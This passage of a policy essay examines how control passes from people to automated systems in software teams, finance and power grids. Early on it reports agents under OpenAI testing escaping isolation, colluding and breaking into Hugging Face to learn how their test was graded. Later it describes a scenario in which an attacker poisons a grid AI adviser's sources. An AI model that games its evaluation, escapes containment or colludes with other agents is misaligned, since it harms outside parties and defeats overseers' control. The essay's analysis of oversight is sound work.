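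The same calculation shows why managers gain more from removing the remaining human checks as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If deciding and delivering also take a third of the time each, a team that skipped delivery entirely before AI could have produced 50% more releases. With AI, skipping delivery cuts the time from 0.71 to about 0.38 and raises output by 89%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think most professional teams resist handing over control quickly. They distinguish *vibe coding*, in which someone tells an agent what to build and doesn't read the result, from *agentic engineering*, in which an engineer supervises the agent and remains accountable. The developer Simon Willison has said this supervision leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. There is good reason to do it anyway. In SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from developers who volunteered their logs, vibe-coded changes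 introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-only ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think stories of agents deleting company databases make the news because such carelessness is unusual, but they also say nobody has the data to detect an increase.

Inside AI companies, as Pistillo and colleagues describe, the handover has gone further than the sandwich suggests and reaches review and some decisions.

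In July 2026 OpenAI, one of these companies, lost control of some of its agents while testing their cybersecurity skills. Hundreds of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how the test was graded (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

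People who study AI disagree about what the incident means. Many in AI safety treat it as a crisis of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and the view of cybersecurity specialists. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to a popular retelling that made the agents sound like a civilisation, but still thought the incident showed a need for much better testing and containment.

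The break-in is relevant to how fast AI companies adopt their own technology, even though it wasn't a handover. OpenAI was running more than a thousand agents at once, and its staff didn't understand what the agents were doing together. In October, METR reported that outside testers had found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

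### What explains the difference in speed

Taxis and code differ in too many ways for us to tell from these two cases which difference matters. Two more cases help: Michigan let MiDAS make fraud findings, and social media companies let algorithms choose what billions of people see.

| | Driverless taxis | Code at AI companies | Michigan's fraud findings | Social media feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
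| Speed of handover | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Needs an outsider's permission | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harm from one error | Can be fatal | Usually small, sometimes severe | Often severe | Usually small |
| Ease of checking | Crashes are obvious | Tests catch many errors | Someone must reopen the case | Very hard |
| Who suffers first | Passengers and other road users | Mostly the company | Claimants | Users |

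The harm from an error can't fully explain how quickly institutions automate, because a false accusation of fraud can ruin someone and Michigan automated those findings anyway. Ease of checking doesn't explain it either. Driverless taxis were introduced slowly and Michigan automated quickly, even though crashes are easier to notice than wrong fraud findings.

Regulation could explain all four cases, since only the taxis needed outside permission. But that leaves open why some technologies are regulated more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media and find two differences. When a car crashes, people can usually tell which product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still argue about what harm social media feeds do. Societies have also had more than a century to work out who is responsible for road safety, and in the early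 decades of the car they didn't think it was the manufacturer.

The other three moved fast partly because of who bore the harm. AI companies could adopt coding agents quickly because they bore most of the harm from mistakes themselves, noticed the mistakes soon and could reverse them. Hugging Face's experience in July suggests that AI companies' mistakes can also harm others. Michigan could adopt MiDAS quickly because the people it harmed had little power to stop it.

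Four hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest where the adoption premise is likely to hold. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where regulation was absent. Michigan is a counterexample if MiDAS counts as AI. Even if the system was primitive, the case matters because it combined the conditions most likely to produce a fast and badly supervised handover. The agency needed nobody's permission, the errors were hard to see, and other people suffered the consequences.

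Governments could require permission for more kinds of handover, as they did for taxis. They would then need to hear about failures, and the laws on reporting them are still incomplete. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty has important limits and that incidents like the one in July could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty with its purpose in mind.

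## Finance: automated trading and AI agents in banks

Stock and futures exchanges went through a handover from people to software before today's AI existed. In the 1980s, people still made many trades by shouting across a trading floor or by telephone. By January 2010, firms that trade in fractions of a second accounted for half or more of American share trading, according to estimates cited by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In automated trading, as the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described it that year, a firm sets the timing, price and quantity of its orders in advance and a program sends them, often without human intervention.

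People still chose the strategies and could switch the programs off, but the programs had operational control of the trading. Most followed fixed rules and were far simpler than an AI agent. But they acted faster than anyone could check, so their failures and the controls that followed are the best record we have of how oversight catches up with a handover.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, share prices had been falling all day because of fears about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, according to the SEC and CFTC staff report *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell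 Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that a trader could have managed the sale personally. The company instead used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

The algorithm used heavy trading volume as a sign that plenty of people wanted to buy. Its target for each minute was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, so if 20,000 changed hands in one minute, the target for the next was 1,800. But high-frequency trading firms were buying contracts and quickly selling them on, often to one another, which raised the volume and sped up the algorithm's selling. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

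By then there were few real buyers left. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reports that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. At 2:45:28 this triggered a safeguard in the exchange's software, which stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price rose by more than 40 points. The mutual fund company's algorithm kept selling for several more minutes while prices rose, so the sale can't explain the crash by itself. The shortage of buyers mattered at least as much, and the pause gave buyers time to return.

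Individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in companies such as Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but orders went to other exchanges, which had not coordinated their pauses with New York's. More than two minutes after the futures pause, Accenture shares sold for one cent. This account comes from CME Group, which had an interest in showing that it had handled the day better than the stock exchanges had.

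SEC and CFTC staff found that buyers were also missing because many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that employees could assess the situation. This human checkpoint was sensible for each firm, but when many firms stopped at once, some sell orders could be filled only at placeholder bids of a cent. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had just been.

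Working out what had happened took much longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from May 18, full findings from September 30 and recommendations from the following February. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, and he pleaded guilty the next year. The futures exchange's pause had worked without any of this knowledge, and it met the timing condition for oversight because somebody had written it beforehand.

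### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software to handle orders from small investors. According to the SEC's order in the case, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders reactivated it. The old program couldn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

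UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that Knight sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The loss averaged about $10 million a minute but only about $115 per order. Requiring a person to approve every large order would probably have caught very little, because the individual orders were small.

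Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight's risk-monitoring tool wasn't linked to the system that sent orders, so it couldn't stop them when the firm passed its own limits. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* adds that the orders kept going out while the technology staff looked for the fault. The staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers run the old program too. They had the authority to intervene and did so within the hour, but they made the problem worse because they didn't understand it.

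A company can have strong financial reasons to supervise its software well and discover only during a failure that it hasn't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to resist giving AI too much unsupervised work because mistakes would make it bad business. Knight had that incentive, since it bore nearly all of the large losses from its mistakes, but it hadn't connected its risk monitor to its orders.

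The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed limits on the firm's total credit and capital, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. Most of the rule had already been in force for a year when Knight's software failed. In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

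### How many years the controls took

Any measure of the delay depends on when adoption began. One reasonable starting point is April 2001, when American exchanges finished switching share prices from fractions of a dollar to cents. The switch reduced what human dealers could earn on each trade and favoured firms that could trade large volumes by computer.

| Control | What it does | Took effect | Time after the 2010 crash | Time after April 2001 |
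|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single shares | Stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes after a 10% move | June 2010 | 5 weeks | 9 years |
| Market access rule | Makes brokers block mistaken orders and orders beyond preset limits | July 2011 | 14 months | 10 years |
| Price bands | Prevent trades too far from a share's recent price | April 2013 | 3 years | 12 years |
| Regulation SCI | Makes exchanges test their systems and report failures | November 2015 | 5½ years | 14½ years |
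| Consolidated audit trail | Lets regulators follow an order across all exchanges | June 2020 (first reports) | 10 years | 19 years |

The first three controls, which act directly on prices and orders, therefore came 9 to 12 years after adoption took off. Measured from January 2010, when high-frequency firms already did half the trading, the delay is five months to a little over three years. The 9-to-12-year range seems the better measure of the oversight gap, since the markets were exposed to fast, faulty software throughout the 2000s.

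Exchanges already had trading halts for the whole stock market, introduced in 1988 after the crash of October 1987. But in 2010 a halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and that year's crash stopped a little short of that. Regulators could also act quickly once they had a reason. Two weeks after the 2010 crash, the SEC was already working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. The slowest item in the table, the one that would help officials understand a crash, needed data from every exchange and broker.

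The newer controls have worked, with some side effects. On August 24, 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, mostly in funds that trade like shares. Some pauses made the funds harder to price because traders couldn't see what the shares inside them were worth. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide halts with lower thresholds stopped trading four times, and the market reopened each time.

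### What this history supports

People who expect a fast handover can fairly cite this history as an example of oversight growing slowly. Competing firms gave control to software for about a decade before regulators required basic limits on it, and regulators acted only after a crash. A rule was in place by the time of Knight's losses, but it didn't prevent them.

Automated trading is a much weaker example of lasting harm. The market recovered within half an hour in 2010, the exchanges reversed the worst trades, and Knight's customers did not have to pay for its error. Regulators then put limits on the software without bringing back the floor traders. People who expect a gradual, manageable transition can reasonably cite this as a case where an institution lost the ability to approve each action but regained effective control by other means.

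Errors in trading are easier to catch, contain and undo than errors in much of a bank's other work. Prices are public and show trouble within seconds, a limit on price movements works whatever caused the movement, and an exchange can cancel bad trades the same afternoon. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly closes the accounts of people who receive money from relatives abroad. No public price would fall to alert anyone, and nobody could write the equivalent of a 10% limit without first knowing which closures were wrong. The closures would also be harder to undo than bad trades.

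### What surveys find in banks

Banks and insurers now use AI for many such decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey, run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), of how firms use AI and how much authority they give it. The survey predates most AI agents and is now mainly of historical interest. Of the 118 firms that answered, 75% were using AI. They reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. Others were semi-autonomous, making a range of decisions but leaving critical or ambiguous ones to people. The Bank gives their share as 24%, but its wording leaves unclear whether this is a share of all uses or of the 55%, which would be about 13% of all uses.

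The firms rated 62% of the uses as low importance and 16% as high importance. While 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, 46% said they understood it only partly, and they attributed this largely to using models from outside suppliers. These suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022.

The 2% figure may understate how many decisions AI makes on its own, because it is a share of uses, and some uses involve far more decisions than others. A bank might have 50 uses of AI, of which 49 help employees write reports or search documents and one blocks suspicious card payments without human approval. Only 2% of the bank's uses would be fully autonomous, but that one use might make millions of decisions a day, more than all the others combined.

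*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026) found that 52% of financial firms had adopted agentic AI in some form, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The firms were 203 fintechs (young technology companies) and 149 traditional institutions. Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions. More than half of all the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI, so many of the deployments must be small. Four of the five most common uses of AI were in internal operations such as process automation and software engineering.

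The British and Cambridge surveys produced very different results partly because agents improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and partly because the Cambridge survey covered 151 jurisdictions and many more fintechs. But the results would differ even if both surveys had questioned the same firms on the same day, because one counts firms and the other counts uses of AI. If 100 banks each had 50 uses of AI, and half the banks were each trying out one agent, a survey of firms would find that 50% had adopted agents, while a survey of uses would find 50 agents among 5,000 uses, or 1%.

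The word "agent" is also a poor guide to how independently a system acts. The Cambridge survey's 52% could include firms whose agents need human approval before every step. A trading algorithm that sends thousands of orders without approval may not count as an agent, because it doesn't plan.

In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional institutions but only 42% of regulators named the loss of human oversight, together with the loss of skills that follows when people stop doing a job, as a leading risk. They also disagreed about who should answer for failures. Among regulators, 38% put the main responsibility on the financial institution, compared with only 18% of the industry. Firms more often preferred to decide case by case, which could mean that a bank learns only after a failure that it was responsible for preventing it.

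### When an agent must ask for approval

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has tried to answer part of this question. Its draft guidance of June 10, 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, offers twelve non-binding practices from which banks and other financial firms can choose. The tenth concerns human oversight, which the FSB calls meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

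The draft suggests that firms list the actions agents may never take and the actions that need a person's approval. The second list would include high-risk actions and any step beyond the original task. For payments, especially with customers' money, a firm might require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, or keep agents out of the payment system so that a person has to carry out each transaction. Firms should also keep a record of what each agent did.

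Knight's experience suggests that a bank would need to limit the total an agent can move in an hour, as well as the size of each transaction. It would also need software that enforces the hourly limit immediately. A limit on each transaction doesn't stop a fault that produces thousands of small ones. If an agent needs approval only for payments above $10,000, it could send 10,000 mistaken payments of $5,000 each, a total of $50 million, without approval. The market access rule already requires brokers to have limits on totals.

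In the draft, financial officials are also doubtful about relying on a human in the loop. They list human approval of every decision as one option among several, suited to work such as health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. They warn about overreliance on AI and about oversight that only satisfies a compliance checklist. They advise firms to investigate reviewers who always agree with an agent, and to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. Experiments discussed later address whether such measures make reviewers more alert. The officials expect that as firms add more uses of AI, AI may have to do some of the monitoring, with people responding to its alerts. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reads the draft as acknowledging how little human review can achieve at scale.

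The board's final guidance, published on October 15, recommends more human involvement than the draft did. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that, under the guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and should supervise higher-risk uses more closely. The board said it had strengthened its advice because of comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks that agents bring.

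The final version also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees could have misled managers, because an agent asked to shorten a queue of fraud alerts might close them all unread, which an employee would know not to do. An agent's good record on last month's alerts would also be weaker evidence of future performance than the same record from a person.

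Triggers let a bank choose where to use its reviewers' time, but they don't remove the conflict between more oversight and too few reviewers. Suppose a bank's agents handle 200,000 payments a day, and a proper review takes ten minutes. If the triggers send one payment in a thousand to review, the bank needs about 33 hours of work a day, or about four reviewers. If they send one in twenty, it needs about 208. Since each firm sets its own triggers and the guidance isn't binding, a bank short of staff could choose the rule that needs fewer reviewers and still say that it follows the guidance. National supervisors would have to check whether the rule suits the risk.

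### Markets that move faster than supervisors

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) that banks might together cause a crisis even if each controlled its own agents well. When markets are under stress, a bank can keep its investments and go on lending, which helps to calm the market, or it can sell and hoard cash, which makes things worse for everyone else. Each bank's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

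A simple example shows how fragile calm can be. Suppose a bank owns a bond that will be worth $100 if other banks hold on to theirs, but only $70 if they sell. The bank can get $95 by selling now. If it thinks there is a chance *p* that the others will sell, waiting is worth on average

100 − 30p

and this is less than $95 whenever *p* is greater than one in six. So a bank that thinks the others will probably hold may still be right to sell first, and if every bank reasons in the same way, they all sell.

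People reason like this too, but they need time to gather information and call meetings, and some hesitate. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to work out the best response almost at once, while watching how other systems respond. If the systems conclude that a shock is small, they may buy while prices are low and end the trouble sooner than people would. If they conclude that others will run, they will run immediately. A crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. AI could make ordinary disturbances milder and serious crises more violent. Regulators would learn little from a long calm period about how the next crisis will go.

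The way central banks usually handle a crisis would not work then. Officials study the problem, talk to the banks concerned and design a rescue, sometimes over a weekend when markets are closed. They have already had trouble with faster runs. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, mostly through ordinary online banking, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

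Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks and regulators build their own AI systems to study the financial system, working with private companies where they lack the expertise. These systems would connect directly to the banks' AI systems. An authority could then ask the banks' systems how they would respond to a fall in bond prices, feed the answers back to all of them, and see whether their combined responses would cause a crash. It could test a proposed rule the same way before adopting it.

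They also think central banks may need to offer support that starts automatically when markets reach a preset level of stress. In the example above, suppose the central bank has promised to buy the bond at $90 if its price falls that far. Waiting is now worth 100 − 10p, so selling pays only if p, the chance that others will sell, is more than one half. The promise makes every bank less likely to sell, and each bank knows this about the others. If the banks believe the promise, the central bank may never have to buy anything.

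The five-second pause of 2010 offers some support for this idea, because a simple rule acted in time when people couldn't have. But a pause costs an exchange very little, while a promise to buy bonds could cost the public billions. Banks might also take greater risks if they knew exactly when help would arrive. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that a badly designed facility would encourage this, though they think a good one would rarely have to pay out. AI agents have not yet caused a crisis, so the prediction about their behaviour rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Banks' systems may have different data and instructions, and some may react too cautiously or too late to join a run.

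The proposal would itself be a partial handover, because a central bank that decides in advance when to intervene gives up the chance to judge each crisis as it comes. Officials would still choose the rule and could revise it in calm times.

Most authorities would need to know more about AI than they do now to write and test such rules. In the Cambridge survey, 40% of financial firms but only 20% of regulators reported advanced use of any kind of AI. Another 48% of regulators were only exploring AI or not using it. Nearly half of regulators said they lacked training or staff. About a quarter used no foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that most of the firms they supervise were already building on.

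## Electricity, water and other physical infrastructure

The automatic rescue that Danielsson and Uthemann propose would be new to central banks, but electricity companies have relied on automatic rules for more than a century. A power grid stores very little energy, so power stations must generate almost exactly what customers use at every moment. When they generate too little, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level of 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe or 60 in North America.

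This can happen within seconds. Suppose the rotating machines on a European grid hold 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and a power station supplying 1.5 gigawatts suddenly disconnects. At first, the missing power comes out of the motion of the other machines. A spinning mass holds energy in proportion to the square of its speed, so a 2% slowdown, from 50 to 49 hertz, releases about 4% of the energy, or 4.8 gigawatt-seconds. If nothing else responds, the frequency reaches 49 hertz after

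4.8 / 1.5 ≈ 3 seconds

and automatic equipment then starts cutting off some customers to save the rest. No engineer could read an alarm, work out what had failed and order a replacement in that time.

### How a power grid is run

Grid operators divide control of the grid into layers by speed. The fastest layer is protection, in which relays disconnect a line, transformer or generator within a fraction of a second if its voltage or current passes a preset limit. The next layers keep supply and demand in balance. NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids, and its *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) says *primary control* comes from local devices such as governors, which raise a generator's output when it slows down. *Secondary control* comes from a central system that tells power stations to produce more or less, through either software or a human dispatcher.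 In Austria, according to the grid operator APG, primary reserves have to respond within seconds and automatic secondary reserves within five minutes. If those aren't enough, staff activate further reserves by hand.

| Layer | Typical time | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Fractions of a second | Relays with preset limits |
| Primary control | Seconds | Governors on each generator |
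| Secondary control | Up to about five minutes | Central software or a dispatcher |
| Manual reserves | Minutes to hours | Control-room staff |
| Scheduling and maintenance | Hours to months | Planners using forecasts |

Engineers automated the fast layers of control long before modern AI. James Watt fitted governors to steam engines in the 1780s, and central balancing software spread during the twentieth century. Nobody approves the individual actions of these systems, so people control them by choosing their settings, testing them and making sure power companies use them.

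### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, more than 50 million people lost electricity when the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The table combines the timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with the fuller account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

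| Time | What happened | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| From about 9:00 | Voltage became more variable | Hours to arrange more voltage control |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes | Operators cut exports and reconnected lines, and the swings died down |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to rise at many points | Less than a minute to respond |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 megawatts | Almost nothing |
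| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected | Nothing |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Nothing |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France failed | Nothing |
| Until about 4:00 the next morning | Operators restored the two grids | Hours of decisions |

The collapse took 84 seconds from the first rise in voltage, and 27 seconds from the Granada failure. Many generators help hold voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. When high voltage made a generator disconnect, the grid lost that help, so voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

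Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have slowed the voltage rise, but operators in Spain switched them on and off by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings were making voltage too low. They had no time to reconnect them. Their other measures against the swings had also pushed voltage up, so their competent response to the swings made the later voltage rise harder to stop.

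The automatic defences also failed to stop the blackout. They cut off customers as designed, but their designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, and no earlier blackout in Europe had started with excess voltage. The panel recommends automatic control of the shunt reactors. This would transfer another task from people to machines, but it doesn't require AI, since a simple controller can connect a reactor whenever voltage stays above a limit.

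People had their best chance to prevent the blackout much earlier, when they wrote and enforced the rules. Spain allowed voltage on its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, the same level above which some generators were allowed to disconnect. At some plants, protection equipment disconnected generators at voltages where the rules required them to keep running. Several large generators provided less voltage support than required, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. The panel also found the causes very similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe.

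The blackout of 28 April 2025 weakens the assumption that grid companies will be careful because everyone will know who caused a blackout. Everyone noticed it at once, but the panel that investigated it found many interacting causes and was not allowed to assign liability. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's factual report came out after five months and its final report after almost eleven. A plant owner could have had a badly set relay for years without any visible sign of trouble.

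The panel did not identify AI as a cause. If utilities give AI systems control over similar equipment, they will have to supervise those systems through the same kinds of settings, inspections and penalties that failed here.

### Where AI enters

Water systems often leave people more time to correct a dangerous change. In 2021 an operator at a treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed it back. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers. Later accounts disputed whether an intruder or an employee had changed the setting.

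Waterworks and power grids both run on *operational technology*, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published guidance on adding AI to it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts the uses by how close they are to the equipment:

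| Level | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| Local controllers | Small trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| Supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of a fault and alerting operators |
| Supervision of a whole site | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance; advising operators |
| Business networks | AI agents and language models that improve workflows or analyse data from the plant |

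Infrastructure operators mostly use narrow predictive models near the equipment, and they use language models and agents mostly for office work. CISA advises against using language models for safety decisions because the models may generate plausible but false information. It also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them."

The agencies want utilities to limit direct control by AI unless a person is in the loop. Where AI changes how equipment runs, they suggest safety limits, readings from separate sensors, and points at which a person must step in. If the AI system performs badly, the process should return to conventional automation or manual operation. Staff should therefore keep practising manual operation, a skill they may lose if they rely on AI.

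Human approval works best for the slower parts of grid operation. In a collapse as fast as Spain's, an AI system that had to wait for approval would act too late, as did the staff who switched the shunt reactors by hand.

Even an AI system that only gives advice can overload people with alarms. The guidance tells utilities to compare a system's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose 5 of a water company's 1,000 pumps will fail next month. If the AI system flags 4 of those 5 and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy pumps, staff get about 54 alarms, of which about 50 are false. Staff could reasonably start to ignore the alarms, and then miss the four correct ones.

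The voluntary guidance also advises utilities to insist that suppliers disclose any AI in their products and let the operator turn it off. Some devices already come with AI built in, and some of those may need an internet connection to work. A utility could therefore acquire AI through a routine equipment purchase without deciding to adopt it.

### Who holds control under stress

An operator who must approve every action may still lose effective control in an emergency. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant advises control-room staff. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, past incidents and notes about the grid. An attacker alters one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that appears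 to follow procedure.

In a scenario from Thapa and colleagues, an attacker uses false information to shape the advice an AI system gives an operator. The operator is tired of alarms, short of time and missing information, and accepts the advice. Other software then reuses the false information, which makes the mistake harder to contain. Thapa and colleagues call this a failure of "control authority", because the attacker determines the outcome while the operator keeps formal control. They ask whether people, AI or adversaries control the outcome, and they recommend restricting what an AI system can do and connect to, requiring human approval for some actions, and keeping a way to undo its changes. Approval fails in their scenario because the operator has no independent information to check the advice against. A second source of information, such as a direct reading from the equipment, would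 help more than another approval.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that neither people nor AI can be trusted alone in a crisis. AI may fail when events go beyond what its designers assumed, while stress and too much information narrow people's attention. But people can interpret an unfamiliar situation, improvise and weigh one harm against another. Sharma and Pursiainen would therefore let machines stabilise a grid instantly, but have people approve each major step in restoring service and set the goals and limits in the wider crisis.

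The Iberian blackout fits this division fairly well. Restoring power took about fifteen hours, and several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local power stations failed, so engineers had to bring in electricity from neighbouring areas. An AI adviser might have helped them compare options. The collapse is a harder case, because the automatic defences weren't designed for that kind of failure and people were too slow to take over. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the cascade, regardless of whether people or machines were in charge.

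### How many AI systems act without approval

Evidence of AI acting without approval in grids and waterworks is thin. CISA lists established and potential uses of AI together and names no real site. Sharma and Pursiainen explain which tasks would suit full automation but don't report an installation where AI performs them, and the grid company in *SoK* is invented. None of these sources documents a named utility where AI acts alone, but none is a count of such systems, and utilities have security reasons to keep their controls secret. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence of how many exist.

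The clearest public examples of AI controlling physical equipment come from other industries, and the evidence for them comes from the companies themselves. In 2018 Google said that AI was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres, within limits set by operators who could take back control at any time. In early 2022 an AI system from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Both cases suggest that AI can do this for long periods when the task is narrow and engineers set the limits, but they don't show that electricity or water companies have done the same.

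### The Carnegie study

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study published on December 3 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core work of American infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. It says AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, among other functions. What this means for the handover depends heavily on which grid tasks AI performs. A grid company that depends on AI to forecast tomorrow's demand can fall back on a worse forecast, but one that depends on AI to switch equipment may have no other method that is fast enough.

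The study's main evidence is historical. In the 1990s utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and they have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. It also cites large failures at cloud computing companies, which its three authors had warned about in 2024. These precedents show that companies will adopt a useful technology before securing it and that depending on a few suppliers can spread a failure widely, but not how much authority utilities have given to AI.

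Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, says industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are adding security monitoring. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in the warning. Thapa and colleagues also say that infrastructure companies are adopting generative AI and agents faster than they are developing ways to check them. Measuring the gap would require counting the functions that AI controls and finding out how many have tested limits and a working alternative.

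In the Carnegie study, Pendleton and colleagues predict that AI will gradually displace workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. They want safeguards now, while companies are still investing heavily, because they expect later changes to be difficult and prohibitively expensive.

The internet precedent supports part of this. Utilities did add security after connecting their systems, but at a high cost and with many gaps. Safeguards are also cheaper to add early. A water company that orders 200 pump controllers can ask for a manual bypass on each one. If it waits ten years, it may have to send engineers to every site and stop the pumps while they work. That makes delay expensive, but it doesn't show that correction will become impossible or when safeguards will stop being cheap to add.

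According to the study, AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, since AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. This could make recovery from a blackout harder. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, voice communications failed at some distribution companies and power plants, which slowed the restoration of power. A utility whose AI system ran in a distant data centre could lose contact with it when staff needed it most. CISA therefore advises utilities to ask suppliers whether their products can work on site without a constant connection.

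### Reasons to expect slow change

Physical equipment lasts a long time. Large transformers, for example, commonly stay in service for around 40 years. If a utility replaced one-fortieth of such equipment each year and bought only models with AI, half of the equipment would have AI after 20 years. Much of the older equipment lacks the computing power and standard data formats that AI needs, and some AI systems respond too slowly for direct control.

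A utility also has to show that a new system is safe. CISA notes that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment, that auditors may be unable to trace its decisions, and that international technical standards for AI mostly cover office computing. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in electricity, gas, heating or water supply. The Act doesn't ban full automation, but it requires makers to design these systems so that trained people with the necessary authority can oversee them and, where relevant, to include limits that the systems can't override.

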